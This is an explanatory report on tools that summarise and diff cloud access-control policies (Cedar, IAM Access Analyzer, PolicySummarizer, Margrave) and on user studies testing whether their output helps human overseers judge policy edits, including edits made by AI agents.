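According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), Cedar's developers wrote a formal model of the authorization engine and proved properties of it. They also test whether the model matches the engine that applications run. Torlak's proofs, described in the previous section, cover the translation from policies to formulas. The engine is written in Rust, a different language from the model's, and the match between the two is tested, not proved. The tests could miss an error, but this leaves much less room for one than if the developers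 had only tested the analyzer on sample policies.

Barnett and colleagues compared IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer with AWS's real IAM engine on about 1,500 generated cases. The cases covered every combination of policy types and, for each policy, whether it allowed a request, denied it or did not mention it. The two agreed in every case. The researchers did not vary the wording of individual policies, since they relied on Zelkova to translate those policies correctly.

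They also wrote a third program that followed AWS's public documentation, and found two situations that it handled incorrectly. One combined a permissions boundary with the `NotPrincipal` element, which applies a statement to everyone except those listed. AWS has since corrected the documentation, but even someone who carefully followed the earlier version could have built an analyzer with the same two errors.

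Shevrin and Margalit built their model partly from AWS's documentation, so they used a test environment on AWS to try each route the model found. This catches routes that do not work, but it cannot reveal routes the model missed. Agenra avoids one source of error by running the same Lean code that its developers proved properties about. But a separate Python program translates each policy into a form this code can use, and Shivakumar and colleagues have not proved that program correct.

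## How do tools turn a policy into a summary or an access diff?

An analyzer that models everything correctly can still leave the overseer with little to read, because it answers queries and somebody has to think of the right ones. In *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, Backes, Berrueco and colleagues explain that this was hard for AWS customers who used Zelkova because they had to work out which properties mattered to them, express those properties as queries and interpret the results. The researchers therefore replaced the question "Is this policy correct?" with "Who has access?", which a tool can answer without knowing what the owner wants. The owner then judges whether that access is acceptable.

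A summary or access diff has to be accurate and short. A policy's formula is accurate but no easier to read than the policy, and a list of every allowed request would be far too long.

### Who has access

The algorithm that Backes and colleagues developed, stratified abstraction, produces a list of short statements called findings. Their example is a policy that controls one resource according to the network a request comes from and the organisation that makes it. In simplified notation:

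```
Allow  from network A or network B
Allow  organisation 2
Deny   from network B, except organisation 1
```

The policy names two networks and two organisations and treats all others alike. The algorithm can therefore group all other networks into one value and all other organisations into another, which leaves nine kinds of request.

| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
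|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Network B | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Any other network | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

A simple tool could test all nine cells and report the five allowed ones. But the number of cells grows quickly, and a policy with six properties of four values each has 4,096. The report would also be longer than necessary, because the organisation doesn't affect whether a request from network A is allowed.

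Stratified abstraction starts with the broadest possible statement. For each candidate statement, the solver searches for an allowed request that no narrower statement would cover. If one exists, the algorithm keeps the statement as a finding; otherwise, it replaces the statement with narrower ones.

| Candidate statement | Requests that no narrower statement covers | Policy's decision | Result |
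|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, from anywhere | Other network, other organisation | Refused | Narrow it |
| Network A | Network A, other organisation | Allowed | Keep it |
| Network B | Network B, other organisation | Refused | Narrow it |
| Organisation 1 | Other network, organisation 1 | Refused | Narrow it |
| Organisation 2 | Other network, organisation 2 | Allowed | Keep it |
| Network B and organisation 1 | All requests of this kind | Allowed | Keep it |

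Narrowing "network B" and "organisation 1" also yields two other combinations, but the algorithm skips them because the findings it has kept already cover them. The summary then has three findings: anyone on network A has access, organisation 2 has access, and organisation 1 has access from network B.

These findings are guaranteed to cover every request the policy allows, so an owner who accepts each finding can accept the whole policy without working out how its statements interact. The algorithm also leaves out redundant findings, and each finding includes at least one allowed request that no narrower finding could cover.

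However, a finding may also include requests that the policy refuses, because findings cannot express exceptions. If a policy allowed everyone in an account except Bob, the finding would cover the whole account. In the example above, the solver skipped three of the nine cells, including organisation 2 on network B. The policy refuses requests from that cell, but the finding "organisation 2 has access" includes them, as Backes and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

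This inaccuracy is safe for an owner who wants to know who might get in, but less so for one who wants to know whether people can do their jobs. For example, someone planning for organisation 2 to work from network B could wrongly conclude from the second finding that the policy allows it.

IAM Access Analyzer has used stratified abstraction since AWS launched the service in December 2019. It computes new findings whenever a relevant policy changes. An owner can archive the findings that describe intended access. For any other finding, the owner can follow a link to the policy that causes it and correct that policy, and the service then marks the finding as resolved. These decisions record the owner's intentions one finding at a time, so nobody has to write a reference policy.

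To test the algorithm, the researchers randomly selected 1,387 policies in use. In 1,222 of them, fewer than ten findings were possible, so any summary would have been short. The other 165 policies had a median length of 91 lines. For 64% of these, the algorithm produced at most a fifth of the possible findings, and for 85% at most half. The algorithm took less than half a second per finding for every policy but one. However, a fifth of 500 possible findings would still be 100 statements to read.

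The findings also describe who can reach a resource, but not which parts of it they can reach. The musician's bucket would presumably have a single finding, that everyone has access, whether or not the policy exposed `unreleased/demo.mp3`.

### Which files a policy opens

PolicySummarizer, an open-source tool that Vatsa and colleagues released in 2026, first computes an exact description of all the resource names that a policy allows somebody to use. A language model then shortens this description, and the tool checks how much the meaning has changed.

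The exact description comes from an automaton, a machine that reads a name one character at a time and accepts or rejects it. Suppose file names contain only the letters a and b, and a policy allows reading files whose names end in `ab`. The automaton needs one state for having just read `ab`, one for having just read `a`, and one for neither. It accepts a name if it is in the `ab` state when the name ends.

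A standard procedure turns the automaton into a regular expression, a compact notation for sets of strings. It removes the states one by one and replaces each with an expression for the paths that ran through it. For this automaton, the result could be:

```
b*aa*b((a|bb*a)a*b)*
```

Here a vertical bar means "or", and an asterisk means that the preceding item occurs any number of times, including zero. (An asterisk in an IAM policy has a different meaning.) Most people would write the same set of names like this:

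```
(a|b)*ab
```

The two expressions match exactly the same names, but only the second is easy to recognize as "anything that ends in `ab`". Expressions for real names are even harder to read, because those names can use about 95 different characters. The musician's policy has only two statements, but its exact expression is more than 4,000 characters long.

Vatsa and colleagues gave such expressions to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, and told it to simplify them. If its output is not a valid regular expression, the tool returns the error message to the model and lets it try again, up to five times. For the musician's policy, the model produced the equivalent of:

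```
(mp3s/A1/.*\.mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*\.txt)
```

In this notation, `.*` stands for any run of characters and `\.` for an actual dot. The overseer still has to know regular expressions to read the output. It covers only resource names, so it does not show that strangers can read these files. Vatsa and colleagues note that the automaton contains the other parts of each request and that the method could be extended to them.

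### Checking the short form

The language model could change the meaning while shortening an expression. PolicySummarizer therefore measures how far the two versions overlap. If *E* is the set of names that match the exact expression, and *S* the set that match the short one, then

overlap = |*E* ∩ *S*| / |*E* ∪ *S*|.

The fraction is the number of names that match both expressions divided by the number that match at least one. It is 1 if the two sets of names are identical and 0 if they share none. Both sets are usually infinite, so the tool counts only names up to a chosen length. The researchers used limits of 100 characters for AWS policies and 250 for Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud policies. The tool can count paths through an automaton instead of listing the names.

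Suppose the model wrongly shortened the earlier expression to `a(a|b)*b`, which matches names that start with `a` and end with `b`. Each expression matches seven names of up to four letters. Four names (`ab`, `aab`, `aaab` and `abab`) match both expressions, and ten match at least one, so the overlap is 4/10, or 0.4.

The user chooses a threshold. If the overlap reaches it, the tool returns the short expression; otherwise it returns the exact one. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1.0 for reviews where security matters most and lower values only for exploration. This is sensible, because a short expression that scores just below 1 can still differ seriously from the exact one.

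Even a score of 1.0 shows agreement only up to the length limit, and S3 names can be far longer. If the threshold is 1.0, the tool could instead test whether the two automata are equivalent, which would cover names of every length. Counting is useful only if the user will accept a lower score.

| Policies | Exact match | Partial overlap | No or negligible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS (546) | 497 | 22 | 27 |
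| Microsoft Azure (100) | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Google Cloud (100) | 94 | 1 | 5 |

The short expression was usually either right or badly wrong. Of the 49 AWS policies without an exact match, 41 had an overlap below 0.2 and three had an overlap of at least 0.95. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 1.0 would therefore have eliminated only three summaries.

With a threshold of 1.0, the tool would return the exact expression for all 49 policies (9% of the AWS policies). This fallback prevents a wrong summary from reaching the overseer, but the exact expression could run to thousands of characters, and the overseer might do better to read the policy itself.

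These results somewhat overstate performance. The model had five attempts at each policy and the researchers kept the best, though the tool can do the same in practice because it scores each attempt automatically. The AWS policies are also less varied than their number suggests, because they consist of 41 policies from user forums and mechanically altered copies of those 41. The Azure and Google policies use the companies' built-in roles, which the researchers assigned to randomly chosen users and resources.

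### Why examples are not enough

Vatsa and colleagues also tried giving the model sample names instead of the exact expression. With samples, it matched only 392 of the 546 AWS policies exactly. On the 41 original policies, the average overlap rose from 0.82 with 100 names to 0.89 with 1,000, then fell with larger samples.

The source of the samples mattered even more. When the solver Z3 supplied the 1,000 examples, the average overlap was 0.32. The model and instructions were the same, so the difference must come from the examples. Nothing requires a solver to return varied examples, so it might return `mp3s/A1/a.mp3`, then `mp3s/A1/b.mp3`, and so on without ever reaching the lyrics.

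A human overseer who guesses the general rule from a few allowed requests is doing the same task as the model. More examples from the same solver may not improve the guess much.

### Comparing two versions

When an agent edits a policy, the overseer may care more about what changed than about everything the policy permits. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes Margrave, an early tool for finding such changes. The paper gives the example of a company that finds confidential information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the edit changed.

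Margrave analyzes policies in XACML, an older standard policy language. It turns each policy into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart of yes-or-no questions such as "Is this person a student?" and "Is the action to assign a grade?" Each path ends in one of four outcomes: permit, deny, not applicable, or excluded. "Excluded" covers combinations that the policy's author has ruled out, such as being both a student and a faculty member.

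Margrave compares two policies by following both diagrams together, giving the same answers in each, and recording the pair of outcomes at the end. Each policy has four possible outcomes, so there are sixteen possible pairs, including four in which the outcome stays the same. Keeping the pairs separate lets the overseer look first at requests that changed from deny to permit, or from permit to deny if the edit was meant to publish something.

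In one example, a university lets faculty view and assign two kinds of grade, internal and external. It then adds teaching assistants, who should handle only internal grades, but a careless edit gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave finds eight kinds of request that the new policy permits and the old one did not:

| Teaching assistant's new access | Also a student | Not a student |
|---|---|---|
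| View internal grades | New | New |
| Assign internal grades | New | New |
| View external grades | New | New |
| Assign external grades | New | New |

Four of the eight involve external grades, which the edit should not have affected. The overseer can notice this without having written a rule about external grades beforehand. After a correction, the diff contains only teaching assistants and internal grades.

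Another edit lets relatives of faculty members take courses and receive grades. Some changes in the diff involve people who are themselves faculty. The reader has to realize that two professors may be married to each other, and that one person could then both assign and receive grades. Fisler and colleagues hoped the output would prompt this thought but did not test it with users.

The output was also hard to read. Margrave printed the worst of the eight changes as `01101001 N->P`. Each digit shows whether one item in a separate list is present, and here the 1s stand for student, external grades, assign and teaching assistant. The researchers said this format was not ready for end users and suggested building a graphical display on top of it.

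Margrave can also check a property of the change itself, such as "this edit does not affect external grades". An overseer may find such a property easier to write than a complete specification, because an instruction to an agent often implies what should stay the same. For example, if someone asks an agent to give teaching assistants access to internal grades, any change to external grades deserves an explanation.

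The 2005 version of Margrave computed a diff in two milliseconds for a real conference-management system with 50 yes-or-no variables. But it required a fixed list of possible values and did not handle complicated conditions. IAM policies contain patterns that match an unlimited number of names, and Backes and colleagues found that listing every kind of allowed request, as Margrave does, was impractical for such policies.

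### Cedar's comparison table

Cedar Analysis produces much shorter output. Its command-line tool compares two sets of policies and prints a table with one row for each combination of principal type, action and resource type. Each row shows one of four results: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable.

AWS's example of the shop that discounts bulk orders shows how much such a table reveals. The edit adds one condition to the exception for limited editions, on the line marked with a plus sign (the example is simplified):

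```
  permit (principal, action == Action::"ApplyBulkDiscount", resource)
  when   { context.quantity >= 50 }
  unless { context.productTypes.containsAny(["limited_edition"])
+          && context.quantity > 200 };
```

The change looks like an extra restriction, but a condition added inside `unless` makes the exception rarer, so more orders get the discount.

| Items in an order that includes a limited edition | Old policy | New policy |
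|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | No discount | No discount |
| 50 to 200 | No discount | Discount |
| More than 200 | No discount | No discount |

AWS's order of 73 limited-edition items falls in the middle row. Orders without a limited edition are unaffected.

In the comparison table, the discounts row has the verdict "More permissive", which is enough to warn a reviewer who thought the edit was a restriction. But the table does not contain the 73 items or otherwise show which orders are affected.

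A verdict can reassure a developer when it should not. When a developer split the photo-sharing rule into three, the table showed "Less permissive" for viewing and commenting. A developer who had just added a rule to block private files might expect that result. The table does not show the real problem, which is that owners could no longer see their own private photos. AWS fixes this by moving the restriction into an `unless` clause on the rule about image files, and both rows then become "Equivalent".

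### One request that makes the difference

A concrete request would have exposed the problem with the photos at once, and Cedar's main command-line tool can supply one. It checks a single combination of principal type, action and resource type, and prints either "VERIFIED" or "DOES NOT HOLD". With "DOES NOT HOLD", it also prints a counterexample unless the user has turned this off.

The check described in Cedar's documentation looks only for requests that the first policy allows and the second doesn't, so it matters which policy comes first. If the new discount policy comes first, the solver finds an order such as the one with 73 items. If the old policy comes first, it finds nothing, because the new policy allows everything the old one did. A script with the two files swapped would therefore print "VERIFIED" for an edit that grants new access.

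The tool also ignores policy templates, which are rules with blanks for a particular user or resource. It prints a warning when a file contains any, and an overseer should check for that warning even when the result is "VERIFIED".

AWS's equivalent for IAM reports a verdict and a location, but no request. In AWS's sample output, the check of a changed policy returns "FAIL" and reports new access in the statement with index 0. That is the policy's only statement, and it covers three actions, so the overseer still has to find out which action is new.

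The location a tool reports can also differ from the statement that was edited. If the musician deleted the denying statement, the bucket would become completely public, and the tool could name only the broad Allow, which would not have changed.

A location is more useful in longer policies. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* recommends giving every statement an identifier, which the tool can include in its response. The page also lists some comparisons that the check cannot make. For example, the check has no information about which accounts belong to an organisation, so it cannot compare new access that depends on the requester's organisation.

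### Verdict, counterexample or full description

The discount edit shows what each kind of output gives an overseer.

| Output | For the discount edit | What the overseer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | More permissive | Which orders are affected |
| Counterexample | An order of 73 limited-edition items | Whether other orders are affected |
| Full description | Orders of 50 to 200 items that include a limited edition | Whether the shop wants this |

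A verdict is most useful when the overseer expected no change. "Equivalent" then means that the edit did not alter what the policy permits, within the limits of what the analyzer covers. A verdict is also short enough to check for every edit, and a program can block any edit with an unexpected one.

A counterexample is easier to judge than a rule because the overseer only has to decide whether one particular order should get a discount. But a single case can mislead. A shop manager who sees an order of 73 limited-edition items might conclude that all large orders now qualify. The full description shows that an order of 200 items gets the discount but one of 201 does not. This suggests that whoever made the edit misunderstood `unless`, which nobody could tell from the 73-item order alone.

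One counterexample can also hide another. Suppose that an agent's edit adds a discount that the shop requested and, by mistake, a second one. The solver may return an order that qualifies for the requested discount, and the overseer may approve the edit without learning of the other. To prevent this, the overseer can describe the accepted access as a policy of its own and have the solver search for a request that satisfies

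⟦new⟧ and not ⟦old⟧ and not ⟦accepted⟧.

If the solver finds a new permission outside the accepted access, the overseer either accepts it or has the agent correct the policy, then repeats the search. When the solver finds no more, the accepted access covers every new permission. The overseer has to describe the accepted access carefully, because a description that is too broad would hide the mistakes the search is meant to find.

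PolicySummarizer can fully describe a policy change, at least for resource names. It builds one automaton for the resources that only the old policy allows access to and another for those that only the new policy does, then extracts and shortens an expression for each. Vatsa and colleagues tested this on their pairs of original and altered policies. The shortened expression was exactly right in 88 of the 92 cases where the altered policy removed access, and in 298 of the 346 where it added access. In 25 of those 346 cases, it had no or negligible overlap with the exact expression. The summaries were therefore less reliable for added access, which an overseer most needs to understand before approving a change.

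## Do summaries and diffs improve people's judgement?

A summary can be exact and still fail to help the person who reads it. Vatsa and colleagues tested most directly whether summaries help, in an experiment with PolicySummarizer, their tool for describing which files a policy allows access to. People judged policies much more accurately with the tool than without it. But the experiment was small and its design favored the tool, and studies of other kinds of solver output have had more mixed results.

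### The PolicySummarizer experiment

The researchers recruited 41 unpaid volunteers through academic and software engineering networks. Some were graduate students, and others were current or former software engineers. On average they rated their experience with IAM at 3.05 out of 5. Each played a security auditor in an anonymous online survey with two scenarios.

In the first scenario, a policy contained several restrictive statements and one broad wildcard that opened every S3 bucket. Participants had to list all the paths the policy allowed, then give an example of an allowed path outside the bucket for reports. In the second, they compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. They had to list any paths that had become accessible and any that no longer were. Everyone did each task first with the raw JSON, then repeated it on the same policies with PolicySummarizer.

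| Task | Correct with JSON | Correct with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 25 of 41 (61%) | 41 of 41 (100%) | < 0.001 |
| Give an example outside the reports bucket | 29 of 41 (71%) | 35 of 41 (85%) | 0.180 |
| List added paths (there were none) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 39 of 41 (95%) | < 0.001 |
| List removed paths (there were none) | 16 of 41 (39%) | 38 of 41 (93%) | < 0.001 |

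Three of the four gains are statistically significant. The gain in giving an example is not.

With the tool, participants' average time also fell from 147 to 108 seconds for the first scenario and from 186 to 106 seconds for the second. Their ratings of mental demand fell from 5.17 to 3.27 on a seven-point scale, and their confidence in the second scenario rose from 2.81 to 4.00 out of 5. Of the 41 participants, 36 preferred the tool to the JSON. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that the times are weak evidence, because everyone had already studied the policies once before using the tool. The ratings have the same problem, and participants could probably guess which version the researchers had built.

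### Could practice explain the gain?

Practice could also have improved accuracy, because everyone used the JSON before the tool. Vatsa and colleagues chose that order because the tool displays the answer, which would have spoiled the JSON tasks. To estimate how much practice could have helped, they assumed that it caused the entire gain in the one task without a significant result. In that task, 12 people were wrong with the JSON and six more were right with the tool, so practice would have corrected half of the wrong answers. They then applied the same rate to the other tasks. In the first task, for example, 16 people were wrong with the JSON. Correcting half of those answers would bring the number of people who were right to 33, compared with 41 who were right with the tool.

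However, the rate of one half is net of people who went from right to wrong. Given the totals, the p-value of 0.180 is possible only if ten people corrected a wrong answer and four replaced a right answer with a wrong one. So 10 of the 12 people who were wrong at first were right on the second attempt. If we assume that practice alone could correct wrong answers at that rate, and that nobody got worse, the estimates come much closer to the actual results.

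| Task | Correct with JSON | If practice corrects 6 in 12 | If practice corrects 10 in 12 | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List everything | 25 | 33 | 38.3 | 41 |
| List added paths | 18 | 29.5 | 37.2 | 39 |
| List removed paths | 16 | 28.5 | 36.8 | 38 |

The higher rate is a deliberately harsh assumption, and practice probably helped less than that. Vatsa and colleagues mention no feedback between the two attempts, so a participant who had misread the JSON had little reason to change the answer until the tool's output contradicted it. The robot experiment by Hurley and colleagues also showed that more time with a set of rules doesn't necessarily help.

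The tool therefore probably caused most of the gain, but the calculation is weak evidence for that. The study could have tested this better by adding a second set of similar policies and having half of the participants use the tool on one set and half on the other.

### Reading the answer off the screen

With the tool, all 41 participants correctly listed what the policy allowed, but six could not give a correct example of a path outside the reports bucket. Anyone who understood that the policy opened every bucket should have found this easy. Some may have misread the question, but participants could also copy the list from the tool's description, whereas they had to apply the description to give an example. The only task that tested whether they could apply it was also the only one without a significant gain.

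The second scenario has a similar weakness. The two policies were equivalent, so the correct answer was that nothing had changed, and the tool in effect gave people that answer. Vatsa and colleagues note that an ordinary policy analyzer could have proved the policies equivalent. Telling people only that the policies were equivalent might have helped them just as much, but the experiment did not test this.

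A participant who answered "none" to both questions without reading anything would also have received full marks. The scenario therefore measured how often people see a change that isn't there. The experiment did not measure how often they overlook new access, which is usually more dangerous. Siu and colleagues found that people were much better at recognizing sound rules than faulty ones, so success on an unchanged policy may not carry over to a changed one.

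Every summary shown in the experiment was correct and complete, and no participant had to use the long exact expression that the tool falls back on. The results therefore show how much a good summary of a short, specially written policy can help fairly knowledgeable readers.

### When the smallest example misleads

Many analyzers give the overseer a counterexample instead of a summary. *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (Danas, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) tested which counterexamples help people correct a set of rules. The study used Alloy, a model finder, which searches for an example that satisfies given rules, much as an SMT solver searches for a request. Model finders normally return whichever example they find first. Researchers have proposed choosing examples more systematically, such as by returning the smallest possible one, which contains nothing irrelevant to the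 fault.

The participants were students in an advanced logic course at Brown University. They had modeled a program that frees an object in memory once nothing refers to it. This method fails when objects refer to one another in a circle, because each one prevents another from being freed. The students had to write a rule that forbade circles of any size. One group saw the smallest counterexamples, beginning with an object that refers to itself, and the other saw the largest.

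| | Smallest examples | Largest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the group | 35 | 25 |
| Went back to Alloy's ordinary examples | 28 | 10 |
| Forbade circles of every size | 3 | 2 |
| Forbade only objects that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Proposed an irrelevant change | 1 | 8 |

Most students in the first group abandoned the smallest examples, and many said the new output frustrated them. So few kept using them that the two groups' success rates are hard to compare, and no group used ordinary examples throughout. Still, the mistake in the fourth row is instructive because those students corrected the case in front of them but not the general fault.

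An overseer could do the same with an access policy. In the musician's case, the solver returned `mp3s/A1/x/y.mp3` to show that strangers can read files in subfolders. If the musician responded by denying access to folder `x`, that would eliminate this counterexample, but strangers could still read `unreleased/demo.mp3`. Running the analyzer again would reveal the remaining fault.

*User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* reports a series of experiments with online workers in which small counterexamples helped in some specific cases and did harm in others. Sullivan (2023), in *Live Programming for Finite Model Finders*, suggests that users have trouble because they see an example without seeing which rules produced it, not because the example is small. Sullivan proposes an editor in which people write rules and explore examples side by side, but the paper describes a prototype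 and does not test whether it helps.

### More examples, or different ones

If one example can mislead, an obvious remedy is to show several together. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*. They recruited 848 people online, then excluded those who had not engaged with the task. Participants worked out hidden rules from pictures. In one puzzle, about imaginary creatures at a dinner party, the rules were that exactly two creatures had to cook and that any cook's child had to cook too. Participants then judged whether each of eight new pictures obeyed the rules.

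Some people saw twelve valid pictures one at a time, while others saw the same twelve in groups of three or six. The layout made almost no difference. With every layout, people classified about 70% of the new pictures correctly on their first attempt.

It helped more to replace four of the valid pictures with invalid ones, labeled as such. Each broke exactly one rule.

| Puzzle | Valid pictures only | Valid and invalid pictures |
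|---|---|---|
| Creatures singing at a meal | 69% | 77% |
| Creatures cooking dinner | 69% | 84% |
| A spaceship's route | 72% | 76% |

These are average first-attempt scores, with one picture on the screen at a time. Only the improvement in the dinner puzzle was statistically significant. People with invalid pictures did no better when they later picked the true rules from a list. On a harder puzzle about a town's homes, workplaces and roads, people who saw both kinds of picture scored 45% and 55% on two attempts, about what guessing would produce.

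For an access diff, the equivalent of an invalid picture would be a request that the policy refuses. For the bulk-discount edit, a tool could show orders of 200 and 201 limited-edition items side by side so that people can see where the new access ends. Dyer and colleagues' results make this worth trying, but their participants had to guess rules they never saw, whereas an overseer can usually read the policy.

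A tool could also state the whole range of affected orders. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested a similar choice with explanations of how a case would have to differ for an AI system to decide otherwise. Some explanations gave a single alternative value and others gave a range. Only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding compared with no explanation. This fits the argument for describing a policy change in full, although the experiment concerned predictions from data. A significant result for ranges alone also does not prove that they work better than single values.

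### Pointing to the responsible rule

Some tools point to the rules behind a result, as AWS's policy check does when it identifies a statement that grants new access. Danas and colleagues compared two ways to do this. An "unsat core" highlights a set of rules that together make something impossible. "Provenance" highlights only the rules that explain one example, so it usually highlights less.

In one exercise, students had to explain why a cat called Kitty Bacon could not join a club for cats connected to him by friendship. The best correction was to add him to the membership rule. Of the 28 students with the broader highlighting, 22 chose this correction, compared with 23 of the 35 with the narrower kind. Six students, all in the narrower group, chose a change that would have broken a definition from earlier in the lesson. Danas and colleagues suspect that the apparently unnecessary highlight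 made students consider the rules as a whole.

Online workers had the opposite result on simpler rules, which the researchers had translated into English. When asked which rule made a situation impossible, more of them answered correctly with the narrower highlighting, by 54% to 18% for an address book and by 73% to 43% for a system of student grades. These figures exclude about 40% of the workers, who had done badly in training. For the address book, the narrower version highlighted only one rule, yet 46% of the workers chose another. People reading a policy may likewise doubt that a statement is responsible even when it is correctly named, especially if the statement is old and nobody has edited it.

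### Feeling that one understands

*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) tested a more elaborate aid with 13 engineers at the German company Bosch who knew formal methods. The engineers first received the raw output of a verification program for a simple airbag system, then an explained counterexample for a more complicated power-steering system. The explanation identified the two conflicting requirements in near-ordinary English and showed the wrong value, the step where it occurred and the correct value.

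Twelve of the 13 engineers found the explained version easy to understand, compared with six for the raw output. But ten identified both faulty components with the explanation, compared with eight without it. The explanation improved the engineers' sense of understanding much more than their performance on this task.

The comparison is rough. The second system was harder, which would hide some of the benefit, while practice on the first would exaggerate it. The researchers had also highlighted the relevant requirements in the raw output, which made it easier to use than the output an engineer would normally get. Still, a tool's designers could conclude too much from a survey that asks only whether users find an explanation clear. The same caution applies to the higher confidence of PolicySummarizer's users, though their accuracy also rose.

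### Showing who has access

Other researchers have tested displays of people's current permissions that don't use a solver. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, studied access reviews, in which an organisation checks whether its staff still need the access they have. They found in interviews that reviewers need to know about each user's job and the history of the policy, as well as what the policy allows. They designed an interface, AuthzMap, around these needs and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants.

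AuthzMap made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it made people's actions more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. A better display can therefore save time without improving decisions. The time saved is still useful to an organisation with thousands of permissions to review, but it should not assume that faster approvals are safer.

Where the information appears also matters. In *Proximity Displays for Access Control*, Vaniea (2012) placed permission settings next to photos on a photo-sharing website, where people were busy with other tasks. Participants found more errors when the display was comprehensive and readable at a glance. Displays that were too coarse, that sat in a sidebar, or that listed who had already viewed the photos did no better than settings on a separate page. This is a reason to put an access diff beside the changed policy in code review,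 since a reviewer who is mainly checking whether the software works may never open a separate report.

Reeder and colleagues' grid also showed people's actual access, but it helped only a little by itself when students had to correct permissions as well as read them. A summary seems to help more when the task is to answer questions about how things combine. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a study in which 20 participants answered questions about how several AI agents work together. (A "policy" there is an agent's strategy for choosing actions, not a set of access rules.) People answered better when a summary showed the coordination directly than when they had to infer it by comparing separate graphs, and they took about as long.

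### What overseers have not yet tried

The PolicySummarizer experiment covered only part of an overseer's work.

| Overseer's task | Tested with PolicySummarizer? |
|---|---|
| List the resources that a policy opens | Yes, with one policy |
| Recognize that a rewrite changes nothing | Yes, with one pair of policies |
| Find the access that an edit adds or removes | No, since the policies were equivalent |
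| Judge who has access, and under which conditions | No |
| Decide whether to approve a policy | No |
| Review a long policy, or many policies under time pressure | No |
| Review a policy that an agent wrote | No |

Approval is harder to test than comprehension, because it also depends on what the owner wants. An experiment would have to tell participants what access the owner intends, mix correct policies with faulty ones, and count mistaken approvals separately from mistaken rejections. AuthzMap came closer to such a test when its participants acted on staff permissions, but they did not have to work out and judge the combined effect of rules.

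The gap concerning agents matters because their mistakes are often in a policy's conditions, which PolicySummarizer's summaries do not cover. For example, correcting the policy that allowed midnight payments would change when managers can pay invoices but not which ones they can pay, so a summary of resources would be the same for both versions.

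## How can an explanation of a policy mislead?

Everyone in the PolicySummarizer experiment saw a correct summary. An overseer at work may see an incorrect one, and may also prefer a plain-language explanation to a regular expression. Language models write such explanations readily. *What AI Can Tell You About Your Authorization Policies* (2025) gives an example. Alice has written to human resources to complain about her manager, Carol, and has put the letter in her company's document system. Asked whether Carol can read or edit the letter, an AI model answers that she can read it, because managers may view all documents that their direct reports own, but that she cannot edit or share it. Asked whether Alice can stop Carol from reading it under the current policies, the model answers no.

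Someone who has never seen a policy language could use these answers. But a wrong answer might be just as fluent, and a person who cannot read the policy would have little chance of noticing the error.

### Explaining a policy and rebuilding it

*Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tested how well models explain nearly 600 IAM policies. For each policy, a model wrote an explanation detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct the policy. Starting afresh with only that explanation, the same model wrote a new policy and explained it too. The model also predicted whether the original policy would allow each of 20 requests.

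| What the researchers measured | Result for reasoning models |
|---|---|
| How similar the two explanations were, according to a program that compares texts | 91–96% |
| How often the rebuilt policy permitted exactly the same requests, according to a solver | 36–94% |
| How many of the 20 predictions were right | 59–68% |

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, rebuilt at least 86% of the policies correctly, except for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rebuilt 36%. Other models rebuilt only 15% to 46% correctly. xAI's Grok 3 had the best result on all three measures.

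The explanations of Claude's original and rebuilt policies were very similar, yet in nearly two-thirds of cases the policies permitted different requests. So if an overseer has a model explain the old and new versions of a policy and the explanations are almost the same, the overseer can't conclude that both versions permit the same requests.

The predictions were poor. The best model scored 68%, while answering "allow" every time would have scored 50%, because half of the 20 requests should have been allowed. Predicting whether Carol can edit the letter is the same kind of task, but it doesn't require a language model, because the authorization engine can evaluate that request and give the exact answer.

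These models date from early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. Even in the same paper, the slightly newer Claude Sonnet 4 explained and rebuilt 41 policies and got 36 exactly right.

Rebuilding is also an imperfect test of an explanation. It can fail when the explanation is correct, because the model made a mistake in writing the new policy. It can also succeed when the explanation is wrong, if the model makes the same mistake in both steps. For example, a model might wrongly treat an asterisk in an S3 pattern as stopping at a slash. It would then explain the musician's pattern `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` as "songs directly in the A1 folder, but not in its subfolders", and write `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` again when given that description. The solver would find the two policies equivalent, and the musician would go on believing that `mp3s/A1/unreleased/demo.mp3` is private.

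### Letting another model judge

Having a second model check the first should catch some of these errors. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) describes LANTERN, a tool that writes policy reports for managers and university deans. LANTERN derives rules from logs of who accessed what, then uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn them into prose. The researchers evaluated the prose without human participants, by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet score how accurately and completely the prose covered each rule.

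| Rules in the set | Average score | Rules with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.0% | 2 |
| 8 | 96.0% | 6 |
| 17 | 99.1% | 14 |
| 22 | 99.8% | 21 |
| 29 | 99.0% | 26 |

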